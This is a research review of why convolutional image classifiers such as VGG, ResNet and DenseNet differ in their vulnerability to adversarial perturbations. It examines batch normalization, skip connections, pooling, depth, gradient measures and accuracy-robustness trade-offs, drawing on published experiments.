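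The proof doesn't cover ResNet's skip connections, because a skip passes its input on with a fixed weight of 1 instead of a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still expect the same principles to apply. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is another exception because it makes the gradients smaller. DenseNet uses average pooling between its blocks and VGG uses max pooling, so their gradients could differ in size even before training.

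To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the gradient sum still grew in proportion to √d, so vulnerability rose with image size while clean accuracy stayed the same. The larger images contained no new information, since a network could recover the originals by averaging the copied pixels, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks, not the data. Adversarial training weakened the effect and removed it when strong enough.

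Image size can help explain why small perturbations are so effective on ImageNet, but not why VGG-16 does worse than DenseNet-169 on that dataset, because both receive images of the same size.

### Theorems on random convolutional networks

The 2026 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Daniely and Mehalel, proves a related result directly about wrong answers. For any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, one gradient step has at least a 95% chance of changing the answer of a two-class convolutional network with random weights. The step's Euclidean length stays constant as the image grows.

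An image's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of values in it, so the step becomes smaller relative to the image. If the constant were 1, spreading the step evenly would change each value by about 4.6/255 in a CIFAR image and about 0.7/255 in an ImageNet crop. The paper doesn't give the actual constant, which depends on the network's depth and its activation function, the operation between layers.

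The proof is a version of the margin-to-gradient argument. With high probability, the random network's output is at most some number a, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along the attacker's path therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so moving 2a/C along it lowers the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips.

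Several assumptions separate the theorem from the networks in PGD comparisons:

- The weights are random, as they are before training.
- The network is a plain chain of convolutional layers with a fixed depth, and the layers may not widen too much from one to the next.
- The activation function is smooth. This excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for it.
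- The number of channels, or values per position, has to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, even in the input. A color photograph always has three.

An earlier theorem does cover ReLU networks of any width. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist in random convolutional networks of any fixed depth, but gives no method for finding them. Its bound on perturbation size depends mainly on the number of input channels, so it is of little use for photographs, which have few channels.

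Both theorems imply that untrained networks are normally vulnerable. They don't show which designs are more vulnerable, and because their constants are unknown, the differences between designs could be large.

### Does wiring matter after training?

The evidence suggests that a network's design affects how much accuracy it loses under attack. Jung and colleagues compared 408 designs with the same image size and parameter count, and the best kept almost twice as much accuracy under attack as the worst. This doesn't contradict the initialization proof, because the designs differ in their skip connections, which the proof excludes, and in their average pooling, which should help according to the proof.

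Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the pooling prediction by training 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10. Networks with average pooling were harder to fool than those with max pooling or convolutions that skip positions, and their clean accuracy was nearly the same. But the benefit was smaller than predicted because training had raised the gradients of the average-pooling networks to about ten times their initial size.

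Khromov and Singh also found that training increases gradients, by an amount that depends on the design. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, on a small set of artificial signals. The largest gradient grew 63-fold in a network with 256 units per hidden layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. Among convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the largest gradient rose with width until the network could just fit its training images, then fell as the network became wider still. Two designs that start with equal gradients can therefore finish with quite different ones. (Larger gradients don't always mean greater vulnerability, since training raises margins too.)

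*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bound on vulnerability depends less on the initial weights as training continues, and eventually depends only on the final weights.

Architecture doesn't determine those final weights, however. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same fully connected network either in the ordinary way or one layer at a time, adjusting the distances between images of the same class relative to those between classes. The layer-by-layer method gave higher accuracy under FGSM over ten runs. FGSM is a weak attack, so part of the gain could be gradient masking, but the result is a reminder that a robustness gap between a published VGG and a published DenseNet can come from training alone.

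### Do gradients and curvature predict the ranking?

If sensitivity near the original image explains robustness, then measuring it should rank networks correctly without any attack. Jung and colleagues tested this on all 6,466 of their designs with two measures. The first is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of all the logits. The second is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. They averaged each measure over ten batches of 256 images, before and after training, and compared the rankings with those from the attacks.

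Both measures agreed well with the rankings under FGSM, and with those under the other attacks at small perturbation budgets. At larger budgets the agreement broke down, especially for AutoPGD. Jung and colleagues consider the measures a good first approach but urge caution as the perturbation grows.

FGSM is the easiest attack to predict because, like the first measure, it uses only the gradient at the original image. The success of PGD and AutoPGD depends on the gradients along the whole path. Suppose networks C and D both have a margin of 2. C's gradient sum is 40 everywhere, while D's is 30 at the original image but rises by 10 for every pixel level the attack moves.

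| Budget | Fall in C's margin | Fall in D's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2/255 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4/255 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 8/255 | 1.25 | 2.20 |

At 1/255, D is slightly less sensitive, as its gradient at the image suggests. At 8/255, D's answer flips and C's does not.

Measuring curvature would reveal the problem with D, whose gradient rises steadily. The gradients of real networks change less regularly. In a network built from convolutions and ReLU, the logits are linear within each of many regions, so they have no curvature there. The gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions, and a measurement at the original image would not detect a boundary several pixel levels away.

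Some of the breakdown may have other causes. The rankings at large budgets are noisy, and no measure could predict that noise. The few images that survive attacks at these budgets are also unusual, so an average over 2,560 images may not describe them. Neither measure accounts for the margin, so tripling every logit would make a network look worse without making it easier to fool.

The good agreement at small budgets may also be partly misleading. The ranking at 0.1/255 is close to the ranking by clean accuracy, so a measure could match it just by correlating with clean accuracy.

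## Which parts of a network's design change its vulnerability?

Batch normalization is the design choice with the strongest evidence of increasing vulnerability. When researchers trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, the normalized versions were 5 to 17 percentage points less accurate under PGD at small perturbation budgets. Early layers also seem to affect vulnerability more than late ones. There is less evidence on skip connections, dense connections and pooling, and much of it comes from FGSM, random noise or indirect measures instead of PGD.

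The most useful experiments change one part of a network, retrain it and attack both versions. Comparing stock networks is much less informative because they differ in many ways at once.

### Batch normalization

During training, a batch normalization layer takes each feature, subtracts its average μ over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

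h′ = γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

At test time, batch normalization replaces the batch mean μ and standard deviation σ with averages stored during training. The layer then only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so in VGG it could be merged into the convolution before it without changing the network's output. A plain VGG could therefore compute the same function as a trained VGG with batch normalization. If the network with batch normalization is easier to fool, the reason must be the weights it learned during training.

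Dividing by σ could cause this. Suppose two features are nearly equal on every training image, and a layer computes their difference, which has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Normalization multiplies the difference by 100, making it as large as any other feature. The network can then easily use it if it helps predict the class. But a perturbation that shifts the original difference by 0.01 moves the normalized feature by a full standard deviation.

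In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, using the same learning rate and number of epochs. Normalization raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on rescaled pixels, or about 2/255 on the original scale. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, normalization lowered PGD accuracy from 27% to 10%, averaged over five seeds.

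A wide ResNet trained with only one batch normalization layer, using an initialization method called Fixup, had 20.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 14.9% for the ordinary version. The initialization changed too, so this comparison is slightly weaker evidence about the effect of batch normalization.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same effect on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 1/255:

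| Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.1% | 92.5% | 70.5% | 63.9% |
| VGG-16 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 95.6% | 49.3% | 36.4% |

VGG-16 beats ResNet-50 here by 14 points without normalization and 20 with it, but Devaguptapu and colleagues found ResNet-50 ahead by 3.4 points at a nominal budget of 8/255. The VGG deficit on CIFAR-10 therefore does not reflect a consistent difference between the two designs.

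Removing normalization could seem to make a network more robust only because it makes the gradients a worse guide for PGD, an effect called gradient masking. To check for this, Benz and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin between logits. VGG-16 kept 63.5% accuracy without normalization and 54.6% with it, nearly the same as under PGD. Galloway and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with random noise, which needs no gradients, and the normalized networks again lost more accuracy. The wide ResNet kept 69% accuracy under noise with Fixup and 58% with full normalization.

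Masking is harder to rule out on ImageNet, where VGG-16 resisted noise better with normalization than without. Galloway and colleagues swapped adversarial examples between two VGG-11 networks, one with normalization and one without. Examples made on the normalized network left the unnormalized one with 58.8% accuracy, while examples made on the unnormalized network left the normalized one with 42.4%. Galloway and colleagues took this as evidence against masking. But Benz and colleagues found that examples made on networks without normalization generally fool other networks more often, so the normalized VGG-11 may have faced stronger examples.

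### How much of the VGG deficit is due to normalization?

The VGG-16 in Devaguptapu and colleagues' comparison had batch normalization, which the original design lacks. Galloway and colleagues attacked published ImageNet networks with and without it, at a budget of about 0.6/255. Top-5 accuracy under attack was 34.8% for DenseNet-121, 22.0% for VGG-16 with batch normalization and 32.8% for VGG-16 without it. DenseNet-121 led the normalized VGG-16 by 12.8 points but the original by only 1.9.

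That comparison is not quite fair, because DenseNet-121 also has normalization and might be more robust without it. ResNet-50 was more robust without it in Benz and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.25, ResNet-50 retained 28.0% accuracy without normalization and 19.5% with it, compared with 15.6% and 6.0% for VGG-16. Normalization does not explain the gap between these two networks, since ResNet-50 led by 12.4 points without it and 13.5 points with it.

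In another set of ImageNet tests, normalization made almost no difference to PGD's success rate. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared four VGGs with their normalized versions on 1,000 images that every network in the study classified correctly. Normalization raised the attack success rate by 3.93 percentage points for FGSM, 1.80 for Carlini–Wagner and only 0.63 for PGD. The PGD difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also be small because PGD succeeded on nearly every image, leaving little room for an increase. Juraev and colleagues suggest that normalization may increase gradient masking, but masking would normally make attacks fail more often.

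### Why would normalization make a network easier to fool?

Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalization encourages a network to use non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they built training images whose robust features matched one class and whose non-robust features matched another. A ResNet-18 with batch normalization first learned the robust features, and its answers agreed with them about 80% of the time. Later in training, it switched to the non-robust features. Without normalization, the network relied on the robust features throughout training.

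When trained on images that had only non-robust features, the network without normalization stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the normalized network began to learn after about 25 epochs.

ResNets trained with Fixup instead of normalization had almost the same clean accuracy as normalized ones, but their input gradients changed less when Benz and colleagues added a little noise to the image. This is evidence against the idea that networks without normalization pick up fewer fragile patterns only because they are harder to train. More consistent gradients usually go with greater robustness, but they don't measure robust accuracy.

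*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the vulnerability to batch normalization's stored averages instead. These come from clean images, so they may fit attacked images badly, and replacing them with averages from the current batch improved accuracy under attack. But stored averages can't be the whole explanation, because Benz and colleagues found that layer, instance and group normalization also reduce robustness, and these compute their averages from each image and store none. Under the same Euclidean PGD on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 kept 29.2% accuracy without normalization, 9.2% with batch normalization and 6.4% to 10.8% with the other three.

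Galloway and colleagues also found that normalization and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, affect how vulnerability changes with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen vulnerability grow with image size in networks that used batch normalization. Galloway's team enlarged MNIST digits and trained small fully connected networks on them. The table gives the networks' accuracy under an iterative FGSM attack at a fixed budget.

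| Image width | Plain | Batch normalization | Weight decay, no normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported |
| 56 pixels | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 pixels | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% |

Networks without normalization still became more vulnerable as the images grew, so normalization was not the only cause. With enough weight decay, increasing the image size from 56 to 84 pixels no longer made a difference. Galloway and colleagues conclude that larger inputs do not inherently make a network more vulnerable, although their evidence comes from simple networks on simple images.

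### The exponential growth proof

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that batch normalization can make a deep network extremely sensitive even when no single layer looks dangerous. They considered a network with linear activations whose weight matrices only rotate or reflect their inputs. Without normalization, such a network would preserve every distance, and its Lipschitz constant would be 1 at any depth. With normalization after each of m layers, some choice of weights gives

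Lipschitz constant ≥ C · e^(γm)

where C and γ are positive constants that do not depend on the depth. (This γ is unrelated to the learned scale in the normalization formula.)

The proof uses two batches of inputs that are almost identical. Some combination of features is exactly zero for every input in the first batch and tiny but nonzero in the second. Normalization leaves the zero unchanged, but over many layers it enlarges the tiny value until it is as big as everything else. The outputs end up far apart although the inputs were exponentially close. Adding a simple classifier at the end produces an adversarial example, because the network classifies the clean input correctly by a comfortable margin but gets it wrong after an exponentially small change.

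This is a worst case, with weights chosen to produce it. When Soleymani and colleagues simulated the construction, the distance between their special pairs of inputs grew exponentially with depth, while the distance between randomly chosen nearby pairs hardly grew. The result for random pairs doesn't by itself show that the network is robust, because an attacker looks for harmful directions instead of random ones. But it does mean that the theorem doesn't establish how sensitive a typical trained network is.

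In the proof, batch normalization also uses each batch's own statistics, whereas networks under PGD attack normally use stored ones. With stored statistics, the normalization layers are fixed and can amplify a perturbation only where the stored σ is small. If exponential growth were typical, DenseNet-121, with about 120 normalization layers, should be vastly more fragile than a VGG-16 with 13, but it kept more accuracy in the ImageNet comparisons.

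An image is a grid of numbers, and most of its content usually lies in a few dominant patterns of rows and columns. Soleymani and colleagues tested a normalized ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, comparing noise that only changed the strength of the patterns already in the image with equally strong noise that added new ones. The new patterns did much more damage, as the theory predicts. Running the same test on a matched network without normalization would make the evidence more convincing, since noise that adds new patterns might do more damage there too.

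### Skip connections

A ResNet block outputs its input plus a correction, z + f(z), so the gradient can pass through the correction or go around it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, write the gradient through three blocks as

∂z₃/∂z₀ = (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

The product expands into eight paths, one of which skips all three corrections. If every f′ were 0.5, the product would be 3.375, compared with 0.125 for a plain chain of the same three functions. This doesn't show that the network would be much more sensitive than a trained plain chain, because training would give the plain chain different weights. A network whose signal shrank eightfold every three layers would be of little use.

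Everett (2026) found in *Transforming Rank* that short paths supply most of the gradient in fully connected residual networks before training. Skip connections keep the gradient from collapsing into a few directions, as it does in deep networks without them. Everett's measure of the number of directions doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, so it doesn't show which network's output a small perturbation would change more.

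Skip connections in one network help an attacker make adversarial examples that fool another. Wu and colleagues made examples on several ImageNet networks and tested them on Inception-v3, which has a different design. Ordinary PGD examples fooled it 23% to 27% of the time when made on ResNets and 31% to 36% when made on DenseNets. They then halved the gradient passing through the layers that each skip connection bypasses, so that a larger share came through the skip connections. The success rate rose from 27% to 45% for ResNet-152 and from 36% to 65% for DenseNet-201.

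These numbers measure how well an attack transfers between networks, not how much accuracy ResNet or DenseNet loses to PGD, where the attacker already has the network's full gradient. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) also points out that an attack using only the skip gradients would succeed less often, because those gradients carry little information about the input.

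A ResNet skip connection has no weights, so removing it leaves the number of parameters unchanged. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) compared small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without skips. Among networks with four filters in their first layers, those with skips were consistently more robust. With eight filters, the networks without skips were more robust at two of the depths they tested.

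They attribute the exceptions to those residual networks fitting the training images so quickly that learning stopped before the stage at which robustness usually rose. Their training curve for an ordinary feed-forward network fits this explanation a bit awkwardly, because it shows robustness falling late in training. The plain networks also became harder to train as they got deeper, so some of the skip connections' advantage may be better clean accuracy. The attack was FGSM rather than PGD, and the two gave quite different rankings for several of Devaguptapu and colleagues' networks.

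Benz and colleagues removed the skip connections from ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 and compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. Removing them had almost no effect on how similar the two gradients were in ResNet-20. In ResNet-56, it had an effect early in training but hardly any by the end. This suggests that skip connections do little to make a trained network's gradients more useful for PGD, though the experiment did not measure accuracy under attack.

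Neither experiment shows whether skip connections make a network more sensitive or just easier to attack using gradients. Attacking matched networks, with and without skips, using both PGD and a gradient-free method such as Square Attack would help distinguish the two. If removing the skips raised accuracy under PGD but not under Square Attack, the skips had probably only made the gradients more useful to the attacker. If it raised accuracy under both, the networks with skips would be more sensitive.

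Comparisons of whole networks disagree on whether skip connections make a network more vulnerable. Galloway and colleagues' normalized wide ResNet, which has skip connections, kept 14.9% accuracy, about half the 28.9% of their normalized VGG-16, which has none. They called for experiments that isolate skip connections. In the 2024 tests by Juraev and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 40% of images for Inception-ResNet-v2, which has skip connections, and 49% for Inception-v4, which does not. But Inception-ResNet-v2 is also larger, and they list it with 164 layers and Inception-v4 with 49.

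### Dense connections and feature reuse

In a DenseNet, later layers receive early feature maps unchanged. Huang and colleagues found that deep layers use these early features directly. They also found that DenseNets needed about a third as many parameters as ResNets for the same accuracy. In one comparison, a DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters performed about as well as a 1,001-layer ResNet with 10.2 million.

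Feature reuse could either increase or reduce robustness. Early features that a perturbation has hardly changed could help later layers correct an error, but the direct connections that pass these features forward could also carry a harmful change straight to the end of the block.

Most of the evidence that dense connections help comes from comparing whole networks, such as DenseNet-169's lead in Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) reports that DenseNet beat a wide ResNet with many more parameters, but this was after adversarial training. Neither result shows whether the advantage came from feature reuse or from depth, narrow layers or average pooling between blocks.

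The effect of dense connections is harder to isolate than that of ResNet's skips because cutting dense connections also removes weights. In DenseNet-121's first block, the sixth layer receives 224 feature maps, 64 from before the block and 32 from each of the five earlier layers. It has 65,536 convolution weights, but would have 40,960 if it received only the 32 maps from the layer before it. A fair test would have to widen the layers to make up the difference while keeping the depth, pooling and normalization the same. Cutting the longest connections first could then show whether robust accuracy falls gradually.

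A second test would run the trained network, unchanged, on an attacked image, but replace the early feature maps with those from the clean image wherever a long connection carries them to a later layer. If this usually restores the correct answer, the reused features were carrying much of the attack. The same replacement in a ResNet of similar clean accuracy would show whether this is specific to DenseNet.

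### Pooling and downsampling

How a network shrinks its feature maps determines what happens to fine detail. VGG uses max pooling, ResNet mostly uses convolutions that move two positions at a time, and DenseNet uses average pooling between its blocks.

Skipping positions can cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. Suppose an attack alternately raises and lowers the pixels in a row by eight levels. Keeping every second pixel turns these changes into a uniform shift of plus or minus eight. On a flat area, taking the maximum of each pair gives a shift of plus eight, while averaging each pair cancels the perturbation.

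A PGD attacker can get around averaging by shifting all the pixels in a window in the same direction. If every pixel moves up by eight levels, so does the average. Averaging removes fine patterns but not coarse ones, so it should help only if the network was especially sensitive to fine patterns. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some benefit from average pooling in their controlled test.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) changed the pooling in a ResNet's stem, the first few layers before the residual blocks, and tested the network with random noise. On photographs of cats and dogs, a 101-layer ResNet had a clean validation accuracy of 87.0% with max pooling and 86.2% with average pooling. Under noise, its accuracy fell to 52.3% with max pooling and 56.4% with average pooling. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so the four-point gain from average pooling is suggestive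 but not certain.

The noise result probably overstates the benefit against PGD, because averaging halves the typical size of four independent noise values but doesn't shrink four changes that an attacker has coordinated.

The same work tested a ResNet that averages at every downsampling layer, a standard remedy for aliasing. It resisted noise only marginally better than a ResNet with average pooling in the stem alone. If the same were true of PGD, pooling would be a less likely reason for DenseNet's lead over ResNet, because the ImageNet versions of both have the same kind of stem, with max pooling, and their downsampling differs only in later layers.

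### Depth and layer position

Deeper networks are not always easier to fool, so the early idea that small changes build up from layer to layer cannot fully explain vulnerability. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) proposed limiting this buildup by capping the output of each ReLU. But Galloway and colleagues found that robustness increased with depth in fully connected networks without normalization on MNIST. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (Cheng and Hu, 2020) likewise found that most convolutional families resisted perturbations better as they got deeper, though each increase in depth helped less. Those perturbations did not target any particular network, so the results are weak evidence about PGD.

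In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) examined which parts of a network make it vulnerable. They divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each. Starting from a normally trained network, they reset some modules and retrained them on PGD images while freezing the others. They then attacked the retrained network with 200 steps of PGD.

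On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. In ResNet-18, most of the gain came from the first seven layers, and the first layer contributed the most. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered.

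This controlled experiment shows where a repair works, which may not be where the weakness begins. Late layers can only use what the early ones pass on, so retraining them can't recover features that an attack has already scrambled. Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked and clean images differ clearly after the first block of a ResNet-50. But they saw the same general pattern in VGG and ResNet, so layer position doesn't by itself explain why one family would lose more accuracy than the other.

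The VGG family offers another clue, because its members add layers in different places. VGG-13 adds one convolution to each of the first two stages of VGG-11, and nothing else. VGG-16 and VGG-19 add theirs to the last three stages. These are Galloway and colleagues' PGD accuracies, top-1 for CIFAR-10 and top-5 for ImageNet:

| Network | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, normalized | ImageNet, plain | ImageNet, normalized |
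|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 53.7% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| VGG-13 | 40.3% | 28.5% | 29.2% | 20.6% |
| VGG-16 | did not train | 28.9% | 32.8% | 22.0% |
| VGG-19 | did not train | 30.0% | 34.2% | 24.5% |

Accuracy falls by 5 to 15 points in every column when the two early convolutions are added, although they add only about 185,000 weights to a network that has 133 million in its ImageNet version. The later additions bring millions more weights, and accuracy rises slightly. This fits the idea that early layers matter most and shows why depth alone is a poor predictor of vulnerability.

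The pattern does not hold on SVHN, where the normalized VGG-11 kept 20.2% and VGG-13 kept 21.7%. Juraev and colleagues also found in 2024 tests that attacks on ImageNet VGGs succeeded less often as the number of layers increased, and they report no dip at VGG-13. A direct test would be to add the same number of convolutions to the early stages of one VGG and the late stages of another, then train several copies of each.

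## Do more accurate networks lose more accuracy?

More accurate networks do not lose more accuracy as a general rule. Su and colleagues found in 2018 that, among the best ImageNet networks of the time, the more accurate ones were easier to fool. Two years earlier, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, had found the opposite with several of the same designs. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 models and found that accuracy and robustness tend to rise together. There is good evidence that standard training makes networks use faint patterns that an attacker can easily change, but it doesn't follow that the more accurate of two designs depends on them more.

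### The frontier among 18 ImageNet networks

Su and colleagues tested 18 networks from seven families, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012) and NASNet (which uses building blocks chosen by a search program). They drew 1,000 random images from the validation set and, for each network, left out the ones it misclassified. For each remaining image, they picked a random wrong class and used binary search to find the smallest budget at which iterative FGSM made the network assign the image to that class.

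They fitted a line to six of the 18 networks, the ones on what economists call the Pareto frontier. A network is on this frontier if no other network is both more accurate and harder to fool. The line is

distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

where distortion is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. VGG-16 has an accuracy of 0.715, and ln(0.285) is about −1.255, so the line gives 0.026. For NASNet it gives 0.011. Halving the error rate lowers the distortion by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.020.

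These are the values on the line for all six networks, not the individual measurements:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Distortion on the line | In pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 9.6 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 6.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 2.8 |

A Pareto frontier always slopes downward, even if accuracy and robustness are unrelated across the 18 networks, so the slope is weaker evidence of a tradeoff than it looks. If NASNet had been both more accurate and harder to fool than VGG-16, VGG-16 would not have been on the frontier.

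Networks off the accuracy-robustness frontier don't follow the pattern. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool, and VGG-16 was both more accurate and harder to fool. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were more accurate and needed slightly larger per-pixel changes to fool.

### Why does VGG do well here?

VGG-16 is on this frontier, yet it ranked last of five networks in Devaguptapu and colleagues' PGD tests on CIFAR-10. One difference is that their VGG-16 had batch normalization, while Su and colleagues used the original design without it. AlexNet and the two VGGs at the robust end of the frontier all lack batch normalization, and the three networks at the accurate end all have it. Batch normalization raised clean accuracy and lowered PGD accuracy in controlled comparisons, so it could account for part of the frontier's slope.

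Image size may explain some more of the difference. This version of NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide, and VGG-16 takes images 224 pixels wide. If vulnerability grows in proportion to image width, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, NASNet would be about 1.5 times as easy to fool for that reason alone. The two networks differ by a factor of 2.3 on the line.

The choice of target also matters, because most PGD studies count any wrong answer as a success. Suppose network V's correct logit leads the runner-up by 1 and a typical wrong class by 8, and the margin's gradient sum is 100 in both cases. Network W has leads of 2 and 8 and a gradient sum of 160. Dividing each lead by the gradient sum gives roughly the perturbation size needed to close it. Reaching the runner-up takes 0.01 for V and 0.0125 for W, while reaching the typical wrong class takes 0.08 for V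 and 0.05 for W. By this estimate, V is easier to fool when any wrong answer counts, but W is easier to fool when the attack must produce that typical wrong class.

| Network | Distortion to reach any wrong class | Distortion to reach a typical class |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1/100 = 0.010 | 8/100 = 0.080 |
| W | 2/160 = 0.013 | 8/160 = 0.050 |

V is easier to fool when any wrong class counts, but harder to fool into predicting a randomly chosen class. Su and colleagues repeated their test with the least likely class as the target and found the same trade-off, with values of 0.031 for VGG-16 and 0.010 for NASNet on the new line. But a test with that target is even less like the usual untargeted test.

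Average distortion could also make less accurate networks look more robust than they are, because each network was tested only on images it classified correctly, which excludes more of the hard images for a less accurate network. Su and colleagues checked this with the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. The trend was the same, so the difference in test images probably doesn't explain it.

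Rozsa and colleagues used an untargeted test. They chose 10,000 training images that all eight of their networks classified correctly, computed one attack direction for each image, and looked for the smallest step in that direction that changed the classification. More accurate networks generally needed larger steps. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the smallest successful step changed pixels by at most one level for VGG-16, five for ResNet-50 and nine for ResNet-152.

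Their VGGs were also the original design, so normalization can't explain why the two studies disagree. The fixed attack direction might explain it, because searching along a straight line can miss misclassified images closer to the original, just as FGSM missed many that PGD found in NSGA-Net. Rozsa and colleagues also attacked training images, which the more accurate networks may have fitted with larger margins.

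A third set of results involves neither the targets nor the fixed direction. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of three networks with the same settings but different seeds. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the changes that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to cause any mistake.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 distortion |
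|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 88.6% | 0.303 | 58.8% | 0.230 |
| VGG-11, normalized | 89.9% | 0.240 | 63.7% | 0.177 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 0.178 | 72.6% | 0.134 |

On both datasets, the more accurate the network, the easier it was to fool. This is better evidence for a trade-off than the frontier, because nobody selected the three networks to fit a downward trend. Still, three designs are very few, and the first two differ only in normalization.

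PGD measured the robustness of the same networks less reliably. With 40 steps at 8/255, it fooled ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 image that the Carlini–Wagner attack had, but it fooled VGG-11 on only 83% as many images as Carlini–Wagner had. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained VGG-11 with Adam, a different rule for updating the weights, that figure dropped to 40%. Yet DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, fooled the Adam-trained VGG-11 on nearly all of these images, and its largest pixel change averaged 0.009, under a third of PGD's budget. PGD therefore missed many errors it could have caused within its budget, which made VGG-11, the least accurate design, look much more robust than it was.

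### Faint patterns that predict the label

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. In their example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

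With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other class barely changes the strong feature, but gives the average of the weak features the same distribution it has for the other class. A classifier that uses only this average then falls below 1% accuracy.

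By the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attacker, however it combines the features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

In 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features. The classifier still follows them at least four fifths of the time, so it classifies at most a fifth of that 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

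In this example, the theorem places no useful limit on robust accuracy when clean accuracy is below 95%. It therefore can't be used to predict whether a network with 83% accuracy on ImageNet will be more fragile than one with 72%, unless someone can measure the equivalent of the strong feature in photographs.

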